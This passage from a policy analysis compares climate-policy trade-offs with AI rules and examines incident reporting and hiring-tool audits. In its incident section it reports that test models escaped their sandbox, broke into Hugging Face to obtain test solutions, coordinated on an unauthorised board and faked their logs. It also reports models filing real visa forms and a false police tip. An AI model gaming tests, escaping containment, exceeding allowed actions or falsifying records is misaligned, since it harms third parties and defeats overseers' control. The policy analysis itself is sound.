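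The added warming is probably small, but researchers disagree about how small. Watson-Parris, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *Surface temperature effects of recent reductions in shipping SO2 emissions*, ran 18 climate simulations with the cleaner fuel and 18 without it. The average warming for 2020 to 2040 was 0.03 °C, with a range from −0.09 to 0.19 °C, so natural variation could hide the effect completely. Smith, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations*, argue that recent studies underestimate the warming because they assume ships emit fewer and larger sulphate particles than measurements of real exhaust show. Correcting this raised their estimate of the extra energy trapped by the Earth from 0.10 watts per square metre to between 0.19 and 0.41. Smith and colleagues used only one climate model,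 so others need to repeat the result.

Particles from all human sources, of which shipping is a small one, now offset about 0.5 °C of warming, according to Watson-Parris and colleagues. When any country cleans its air, some of that cooling is lost.

### Who gains and who loses

When companies trade permits, total pollution can fall while it rises in particular neighbourhoods. Under California's carbon market, which began in 2013, a refinery that finds it expensive to cut emissions can buy permits and emit as much as before, or more. Its neighbours then keep breathing the particles and toxic chemicals it releases along with greenhouse gases.

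*Carbon pricing, co-pollutants, and climate policy* discusses the first study of how this worked in practice, by Rachel Morello-Frosch and colleagues. Between 2011 and 2015, emissions of greenhouse gases and local pollutants from California's industrial sites were almost as likely to rise as to fall. The neighbourhoods where they rose tended to have more poor residents and more ethnic minority residents. These findings do not prove that California's carbon market caused the increases, because the study covers only the market's first three years and a comparison of emissions before and after 2013 cannot show what the same sites would have emitted without it. But they do show that a carbon market does not guarantee cleaner air for people living near the sites it covers.

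*Clearing the Air* argues that an efficient policy would cut more carbon where the clean-air gain per tonne is higher. The choice of sites can matter a lot. *Effects of the low-carbon energy transition on air pollution and health*, by Peng, Campos Morales and colleagues, models Pennsylvania closing half of its coal generation. If the plants that cost most to run close first, deaths from PM2.5 in the state's officially designated disadvantaged areas fall by 3.4%. If the plants nearest those areas close first, they fall by 11%. The cut in carbon is similar in both cases.

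Which group appears to gain more from a policy can depend on the statistic used. In another study that Peng and colleagues discuss, a package of American climate policies cuts deaths from PM2.5 by 13% in the least socially vulnerable counties and by 8.1% in the most vulnerable. But the package saves more lives in the most vulnerable counties, because they start with many more of these deaths. Anyone checking who gains from a policy should look at both the percentage reduction and the number of lives saved.

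### Methods that reveal conflicts

The simplest method is to list the options and score each on every goal. *Analysis of the synergistic benefits of typical technologies for pollution reduction* does this for ten technologies in the steel industry around Beijing, plotting the cut in an air pollutant against the cut in carbon dioxide. All ten reduced both. A scrubber running on coal power would fall on the negative side of the carbon axis because it would increase carbon dioxide emissions. *Emissions Reductions to Meet a Tighter Ozone Standard in the U.S.* compares ways to reduce smog and finds that conventional pollution controls work for most regions but raise carbon dioxide emissions.

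The result depends on which columns the researcher includes:

| Policy | Carbon dioxide | Other effects on the climate | Air quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel instead of petrol cars | Slightly less from exhausts, more from refineries | Soot adds warming | Worse |
| Scrubbers on coal plants | Slightly more | Less sulphate, so less cooling | Better |
| Wood instead of gas heating | Less, if the trees grow back | Soot adds warming | Worse |
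| Low-sulphur ship fuel | Almost unchanged | Less sulphate, so less cooling | Better |

Without the middle column of climate effects, the ship-fuel rule would seem to do no harm to the climate, and the only drawback of scrubbers would seem to be the small cost of running them.

A table can compare options one at a time, but governments usually combine them. The GAINS model, from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, looks for the cheapest combination that meets several targets at once. GAINS stands for Greenhouse Gas and Air Pollution Interactions and Synergies. In simplified form, it chooses how widely to use each measure so as to minimise

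the sum, over all measures, of (cost × extent of use),

while ensuring that, for each pollutant,

the sum, over all measures, of (cut in that pollutant × extent of use) ≥ the required cut.

The model records an increase in a pollutant as a negative cut. A scrubber, for example, has a large positive cut for sulphur dioxide and a small negative one for carbon dioxide, so other measures must offset the added carbon dioxide.

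Suppose a region's government must cut 10,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide and a million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Scrubbers would meet the sulphur target for €10 million but add 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Insulating gas-heated homes would cut a million tonnes of carbon dioxide for €30 million. Replacing a coal plant with wind turbines would meet both targets for €35 million. Working separately, an air-quality agency would buy the scrubbers and a climate agency would insulate the homes. Together they would spend €40 million and still miss the carbon target by 10,000 tonnes. A model that included both targets would show that the wind turbines are the better choice, though each agency would have rejected them as too expensive. The IPCC makes the same point in general terms, and adds that separate rules can waste money on equipment that a later rule makes useless.

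A model like GAINS gives accurate results only if its input data are accurate. Jonson and colleagues used it to estimate how much of each country's nitrogen oxides came from diesel vehicles. The total for the European Union was about 1.5 million tonnes using emissions measured on the road, but about 0.7 million using the legal limits, so a researcher who relied on the official tests would have missed more than half of the pollution.

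Researchers also find conflicts by widening the system boundary, which means counting effects that occur before, after or away from the activity. A study that measured only exhaust emissions would have missed the refinery emissions that reduced diesel's climate gain. Electric cars reduce air pollution in cities, but Peng and colleagues warn that pollution can rise near the power stations that charge them and the factories that make their batteries. *The biomass dilemma* estimates many kinds of environmental damage from wood heating in the European Union over the fuel's whole life cycle. Researchers always have to choose where to set the boundary. Zhang and colleagues, for example, counted the electricity that pollution controls use but not the emissions from manufacturing the controls.

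### Five questions and four verdicts

These cases and methods lead to five questions that one can put to any AI measure:

1. Which causal step of each harm does the measure act on?
2. Which systems and events does its legal scope cover?
3. What would happen without it?
4. Does it raise the other risk, or shift harm to other people?
5. What do observed results show?

The question about causal steps comes from comparing closing a coal plant with fitting a scrubber. Closing the plant removes a cause of both warming and dirty air, whereas a scrubber acts after the coal has burned, on a step that leads only to dirty air. AI harms also arise through steps, such as choosing data, testing, releasing and using a model, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Researchers have to trace the steps to present harm and to catastrophic risk separately. The proposed ban on nationality data, for example, acts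 only on a step towards present harm.

A measure can act on the right step and still miss the systems that cause the harm, so its legal scope matters. Europe limited nitrogen oxides from diesel cars, but until 2017 it tested new models only in laboratories, so the limit did little to constrain emissions on the road. An AI law's scope depends mostly on its definitions of how large a model must be, who counts as its developer, and which injuries or failures count as incidents.

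A measure's benefits depend on the rules and equipment already in place. Sofiev and colleagues found that Europe, North America and Oceania together would account for less than 3% of the deaths avoided by the sulphur limit for ships, mainly because ships near European and North American coasts already had to use cleaner fuel. Similarly, closing a coal plant that already has a scrubber saves fewer lives per tonne of carbon dioxide than closing one without. An AI measure, like a carbon tax alongside a binding sulphur cap, should be credited only with what it adds to existing rules and habits.

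The test asks about side effects because a measure that reduces one risk can worsen the other, as promoting diesel cars did, or move harm from one group to another while the total falls, as at California's industrial sites. Suppose a law required chatbot companies to store every conversation so that investigators could look for people planning to build weapons. The law might reduce catastrophic risk, but it would put millions of users at greater risk of having their private information leaked.

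Other changes can also hide a policy's effect. Peng and colleagues report that cleaner air cut deaths from PM2.5 in China by 28% between 2004 and 2017. Over the same years, an ageing population raised them by 43%, and the total rose by about 10%. Someone looking only at the total would conclude that China's air policies had failed. Reports of AI harm could likewise rise because more people use AI or because reporting has become easier. Nobody can count the catastrophes a measure prevented, so the best available evidence concerns earlier steps, such as a developer fixing a dangerous flaw before release.

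The answers lead to one of four verdicts:

- The measure reduces both risks. It acts on a step towards each, covers the systems concerned and adds something to existing rules. No side effect is likely to cancel either gain, and results so far support the explanation.
- It reduces one risk only. The same conditions hold for one risk, while the measure has little or no effect on the other.
- It reduces one risk while worsening the other.
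- It cannot yet be judged. Evidence is missing for a step on which the answer depends, or the measure has opposing effects and nobody knows which is larger.

Each verdict applies to a measure as a particular law defines it. Two laws requiring audits can deserve different verdicts if one covers hiring software and the other covers frontier models. A measure that reduces both present harms and catastrophic risk may still be unfair, so each verdict needs to be accompanied by a note of any harm the measure shifts from one group to another.

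### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

A power plant's carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide come from the same coal, and engineers can measure both in tonnes. AI's harms and risks don't share a source and a unit in this way. Computing power is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor measure of present harm. The Dutch risk model, for example, needed very little of it. Unsafe chatbots, biased scores and stolen model weights (the files that contain a trained model) also have no common unit in which they could be added up.

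Air-quality researchers also have concentration-response functions to estimate deaths from exposure, but no equivalent exists for AI. Nobody knows how many wrongful accusations an extra audit prevents, or how much an extra week of testing reduces the chance of catastrophe.

Researchers don't even have a starting rate for catastrophic risk, so any figure for its frequency comes from judgment or from models that experts dispute. Peng and colleagues distinguish "shallow" uncertainty, where researchers can attach probabilities to a known set of possibilities, from "deep" uncertainty, where they disagree about the right model and its inputs. In climate research, uncertainty about how particles affect health is fairly shallow, while uncertainty about energy policy decades from now is deep. Researchers can partly cope with deep uncertainty by running many scenarios. One team tested a global carbon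 price in nearly 30,000 possible futures. This works because researchers broadly agree on how emissions, air and health are connected, but they have no similar agreement on which to base scenarios for AI catastrophe.

People and companies also adapt to rules, which has already caused trouble in climate policy. Volkswagen installed software that recognised an official test and fully switched on the emission controls only while it lasted. CREA's *Health impacts of diesel vehicles suspected of using prohibited defeat devices*, a report commissioned by the environmental law group ClientEarth, covers many manufacturers. It attributes about 124,000 early deaths in the European Union and Britain between 2009 and 2024 to excess emissions from suspect vehicles, with a range from 75,000 to 216,000. The count depends on treating emissions above twice the legal limit as a sign of cheating. Cheating did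 not change the chemistry of nitrogen oxides, so outsiders could catch the carmakers by measuring exhaust on the road. With AI there may be no equivalent measurement. Developers can tune models to pass known tests, criminals can switch to models that a law does not cover, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

For these reasons, the five questions can show the direction of an effect more often than its size. Finding the direction only requires knowing the direction of each link in the causal chain. If a rule leads companies to find more faults, and finding faults leads them to fix some, then the rule prevents some injuries, even if nobody knows how many. Estimating that number requires a number for every link, which is hard to get even in a field with good measurements. Physicists agree that cutting sulphur in ship fuel removes some cooling, but their estimates of the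 trapped energy differ by a factor of four.

When a measure has opposing effects, even whether it helps or harms overall becomes uncertain. Diesel cars seemed good for the climate until researchers counted soot and refinery emissions, and the answer then depended on which effect was larger. Similarly, an AI rule might make large developers more careful but drive some users to less careful ones. Without a rough estimate of both effects, nobody can tell whether the rule makes people safer.

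## Incident reporting: the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face breach under three sets of rules

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California and the European Union already had incident-reporting rules for frontier models, and New York had passed its own, which take effect in January 2027. OpenAI notified the EU, but California officials said the breach fell below their reporting threshold.

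### The breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16, it disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI announced that the models were its own.

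OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had made them less likely to refuse such tasks and ran them in an environment without direct internet access. The models found a way out, guessed that Hugging Face might have the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face had already begun to contain the intrusion when the two companies made contact.

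OpenAI then let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study how the models had behaved. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the news site Mission Local. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded.

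Other developers had similar incidents. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test, and Anthropic had already reported intrusions by its own models.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

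- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

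The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". That seems right for the kinds of incident that depend on physical harm or huge losses, since nobody has reported either. It is less clear for deception. The agents faked logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exemption for tests might not apply. Whether the incident was reportable would then depend on whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. METR did not publish its findings until August 26. The office later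 told Mission Local that the law does not make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The breach resembled two of the three kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and a model evading its developer's control, but it did not cause the casualties or the billion dollars in damage that the definition also requires. Apart from the provision on deception, California's reporting rule depends on how much harm an event caused, so the state may not learn of an event that shows how a much worse one could happen. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

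California has one other source of information about models that stay inside a company. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. But these summaries describe what a developer thinks could go wrong, and the developer decides what to assess.

The state also has few ways to check whether companies report what they should. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

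### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's four kinds of incident almost word for word but sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

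The reporting duty takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not require OpenAI to report to New York in July. Even if the duty had been in force, the result would probably have been the same as in California, because New York's shorter deadline doesn't apply to events outside the definition.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's rule has a lower threshold. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

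- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to require a report, and so is a serious violation of rights in which nobody is hurt. The report must come "without undue delay", but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* explains that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one. Euractiv also reports a second OpenAI incident, known as RubyGems, for which the company filed no formal report. The AI Office still knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI.

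Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis from China, argues that this may exempt unreleased models from reporting. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also doubts that OpenAI had to report. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, consider this breach reportable but warn that future ones may not be. The case for an exemption would probably have been stronger if the prototype had acted alone, because it was the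 only model involved that OpenAI described as "pre-release".

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2. Huxiu reports that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 developers by the end of that month. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office had questioned both companies about their summer incidents because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The questioning is the clearest sign so far that a reporting law adds something to voluntary disclosure, though no one has yet shown that it led either company to change a safeguard.

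### Two present harms under the same rules

Suppose an employer's software for scoring job applicants gives women lower scores. The California and New York laws do not cover such single-purpose software, just as they do not cover the Dutch risk model. Even if a frontier model did the scoring, its developer would not have to report this, because nobody is physically hurt.

Now suppose a chatbot built on a frontier model encourages a user's suicidal thoughts, and the user dies. Families have sued developers over such deaths. In California and New York, the developer would have to report the death only if it resulted from "loss of control" of the model, a phrase that neither law defines. The developer would have a good argument for not reporting, because a chatbot that gives harmful answers has not escaped anyone's control in the ordinary sense. Under the EU's frontier rule, the death is a serious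 incident if the model led to it even indirectly. The developer could still dispute causation by arguing that the user's illness caused the death.

The EU has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and for deciding who receives public benefits. Their providers must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. This duty would cover the biased hiring software and probably a system like the Dutch one, but usually not an ordinary chatbot. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

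| Reporting channel | Hugging Face breach | Biased hiring software | Suicide linked to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Below the threshold, according to officials | Not covered | Only if it counts as loss of control |
| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not covered | Only if it counts as loss of control |
| EU rule for frontier models | Reported, though the duty is disputed | Covered if a frontier model is responsible | Covered if the model led to the death |
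| EU rule for high-risk systems | Not covered | Covered from December 2027 | Usually not covered |
| Open incident databases | Covered once public | Covered if someone notices | Covered if someone makes it public |

Open databases cover far more kinds of harm than any of these laws do. The AI Incident Database collects cases submitted by the public, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s monitor gathers them from the news. News outlets have recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents involving AI systems since 2014, according to Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* gives examples of AI incidents, such as a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and facial recognition that wrongly flagged women and Black, Latino and Asian shoppers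 as shoplifters. It also describes the databases as fragile because they depend on volunteers, reports from citizens and irregular donations.

Databases also miss whatever outsiders cannot see. They would have no record of a model that escaped its test environment and then stopped, unless the developer made the escape public. Discrimination can stay hidden too, because a rejected job applicant rarely learns how the software scored other people. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), the paper that CSET's explainer summarises, therefore proposes combining compulsory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from citizens.

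Developers also share some information among themselves, but mainly about catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to exchange information on security flaws, attacks on models and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, so it would give a developer no reason to warn the others if it found its chatbot worsening users' delusions.

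### How a report can prevent the next incident

Incident reporting helps only if someone detects the incident, investigates why it happened, corrects the fault and warns others who might have the same one. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, apply this reasoning to violations of rights as well as to safety failures. A warning about one company's weak test environment, or about its chatbot encouraging self-harm, can lead other companies to check their own systems for the same fault.

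Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, looks for patterns and warns the people who can fix the hazard. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but accidents and crimes aren't covered. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so reports of them show which safeguards keep failing before a failure kills anyone.

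Events in the summer of 2026 gave some evidence that the same process can work for AI. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. OpenAI deactivated its prototype, reported the flaw that the models had exploited to the software's maker, and tightened its internal controls even though this slowed its research. No reporting law had required OpenAI's public disclosure, so the example supports the idea that reports prevent harm but gives little evidence about whether existing laws produce the necessary reports.

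Most countries have even less in place. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Kara's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (Kara, 2026), a policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, recommends seven changes to the rules for frontier models. Most address weaknesses the breach exposed.

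1. Require developers to report near misses. An intrusion that injured nobody could then qualify.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would settle the European dispute about unreleased models.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI chose which period METR and Redwood Research could examine and kept its own safeguards off limits.
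4. Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face could not do this for the agents that attacked it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep. Investigators need reliable records, especially when agents may falsify their own logs.
6. Test "safe harbour" arrangements, which give a company some legal protection if it reports early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the plan, and share the lessons across the industry.

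Requiring developers to report incidents during tests may be the most important change for catastrophic risk, because developers often first see dangerous behaviour in tests. Lawmakers have tended to exempt these incidents. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on July 23, cites the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not cover the breach. The draft is dated July 13, before the breach became public.

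Kara's brief concerns frontier developers, so adopting all seven recommendations would not require anyone to report the biased hiring software. For present harms, the gain would be reports of incidents in which a frontier model injures or deceives people outside the company. Several such incidents came to light in October.

### Visa forms and a new federal process

Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it. This happened in May and August. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported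 the incidents to the government.

In July, another of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months. A shorter legal deadline would not have helped much, because the deadlines in California and New York start only when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. To get quick reports, a law also has to require developers to monitor what their models do.

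At the time, no general federal rule required AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the narrower duties that might apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and state laws require notice when certain personal data leaks. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it to anyone.

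After the visa episode, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's limits or human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also defines near misses and provides ways to report them.

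This definition covers what the agents did at Hugging Face and probably the visa forms, while California's threshold covers neither. The definition leaves out most discrimination, because a hiring tool that marks women down is doing its assigned task badly, not escaping its limits. It also leaves out cases where an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, though the task force plans to collect reports of those too. For now, much depends on the companies' goodwill, because at the end of November they still decided how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

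### Reporting beyond frontier models

Matias and Zhang argue that rules based on computing power cover too few sources of danger. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on ordinary local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Meta's Muse, a system for running agents, reached more than four million users soon after its release in September. Because an agent's danger depends on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it, Matias and Zhang want the law to cover these as well as its training.

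They also want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot see what happens to it. The company that builds a product on the model, or the hospital or employer that uses the product, is more likely to notice a problem.

This would do more for present harms than any change to the frontier rules, because discrimination and unsafe advice often arise in ordinary products. It could also reduce catastrophic risk by revealing misuse of open models that their developers never see. But it would involve many small organisations with little experience investigating AI failures. Matias and Zhang acknowledge that no standards exist for describing AI incidents or analysing their causes, and that training can reward models for misleading the people who investigate them. They suggest making reports cheaper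 to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

### Overload, lawsuits and leaks

Broader duties could produce more reports than an agency can read. The number from frontier developers looks manageable. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR proposes that companies log every incident but that only the most serious receive a deeper investigation. The problem is more serious for ordinary products, because a single biased tool may affect thousands of applicants. A regulator could ask for one report per fault instead of one per victim, but it would still need staff to decide which reports are urgent. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list how reports are sorted among the choices that will determine how well California's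 law works.

The fear of legal exposure is harder to address. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. As Hoefer observes, a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. California's attorney general announced an investigation after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and other companies will have noticed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but that exemption does not keep them out of lawsuits.

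A safe harbour could encourage companies to be candid, but it might disadvantage people who have already been harmed. If reporting a chatbot death protected the developer from the family's lawsuit, the law might prevent later deaths by denying that family compensation. Lawmakers could adopt a narrower rule from aviation, where the regulator waives its own penalties for honest mistakes but gives accidents no protection. They could also stop plaintiffs from using the report itself but let them prove the same facts from other evidence.

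Reports can also help attackers if they describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. The state laws therefore restrict access to sensitive material and publish only anonymous summaries once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. This protects the public from copycats but makes the reports much less useful to other developers, who may need a warning within days. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes getting timely, usable information to the right recipients. A regulator could send technical details only to those who can fix the fault and publish a general account later. Reports of present harms usually carry less of this risk, since knowing that a hiring tool is biased gives an attacker very little.

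### Verdict

It is too early to judge incident reporting under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws address a real step towards catastrophe, but California's threshold excluded the best-documented loss-of-control incident so far, and New York's reporting requirement has not taken effect. Even if both laws worked well, they would probably reduce only catastrophic risk, because they require almost no reports of present harm.

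It is also too early to judge the EU's rules, though they have a better chance of reducing both present harms and catastrophic risk. They cover single deaths and violations of rights, and the AI Office has already asked for more than companies volunteered. The outcome depends on how the EU treats unreleased models and whether the reporting duty for high-risk systems takes effect in December 2027 as planned.

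A law that combined Kara's changes with Matias and Zhang's wider duties would probably reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk, provided the regulator had enough staff to follow up the reports. Any safe harbour in the law would have to let injured people sue, because otherwise they would go uncompensated for the sake of everyone else's safety.

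## Audits: New York City's hiring-tool law and Illinois's frontier-model law

Incident reporting depends on a company noticing a problem and admitting it. An outside auditor may find the problem before it hurts anyone. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring audits of hiring software to expose discrimination against job applicants. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028 to reduce catastrophic risk. Neither law covers the other's problem, but some parts of an audit could help with both.

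### What a bias audit computes

New York City's Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or sort people for hiring or promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, employers may not use such a tool in the city without getting a bias audit and telling candidates about the tool. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary on its website.

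The auditor compares how often the tool favours each race and sex, using two figures:

selection rate = applicants in the group whom the tool advances ÷ all applicants in the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

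American regulators have long used a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The women in the example have a ratio of exactly 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

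The ratio also leaves out anyone whose race or sex the employer doesn't know. Suppose 20 more women apply in the example without stating their sex. If the tool rejects them all, the women's true selection rate is 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33, and their impact ratio is 0.67. If the tool advances them all, the rate is 60 ÷ 120, or 0.5, and the ratio is 1. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.8 could therefore have a serious disparity or none.

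Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to published audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the unlikely worst case, where all those applicants belonged to the group being examined, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that those applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

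### Who complied

Five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can use identical software but only one may need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer with no published audit may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be breaking the law, and outsiders cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

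Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. This may help explain why nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits in 44 reports from July 2023 to early November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry survey found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit contains many ratios.

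Some audits contained almost no information about the tool. About 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of data from real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few applicants. At least one auditor produced the test scores with a random-number function. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit based on few or none of its own applicants. Employers set different cut-off scores for the same tool, and a tool that treats groups similarly at one cut-off may treat them differently at another.

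### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff rang the city's hotline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The comparison doesn't cover employers that published no audit.

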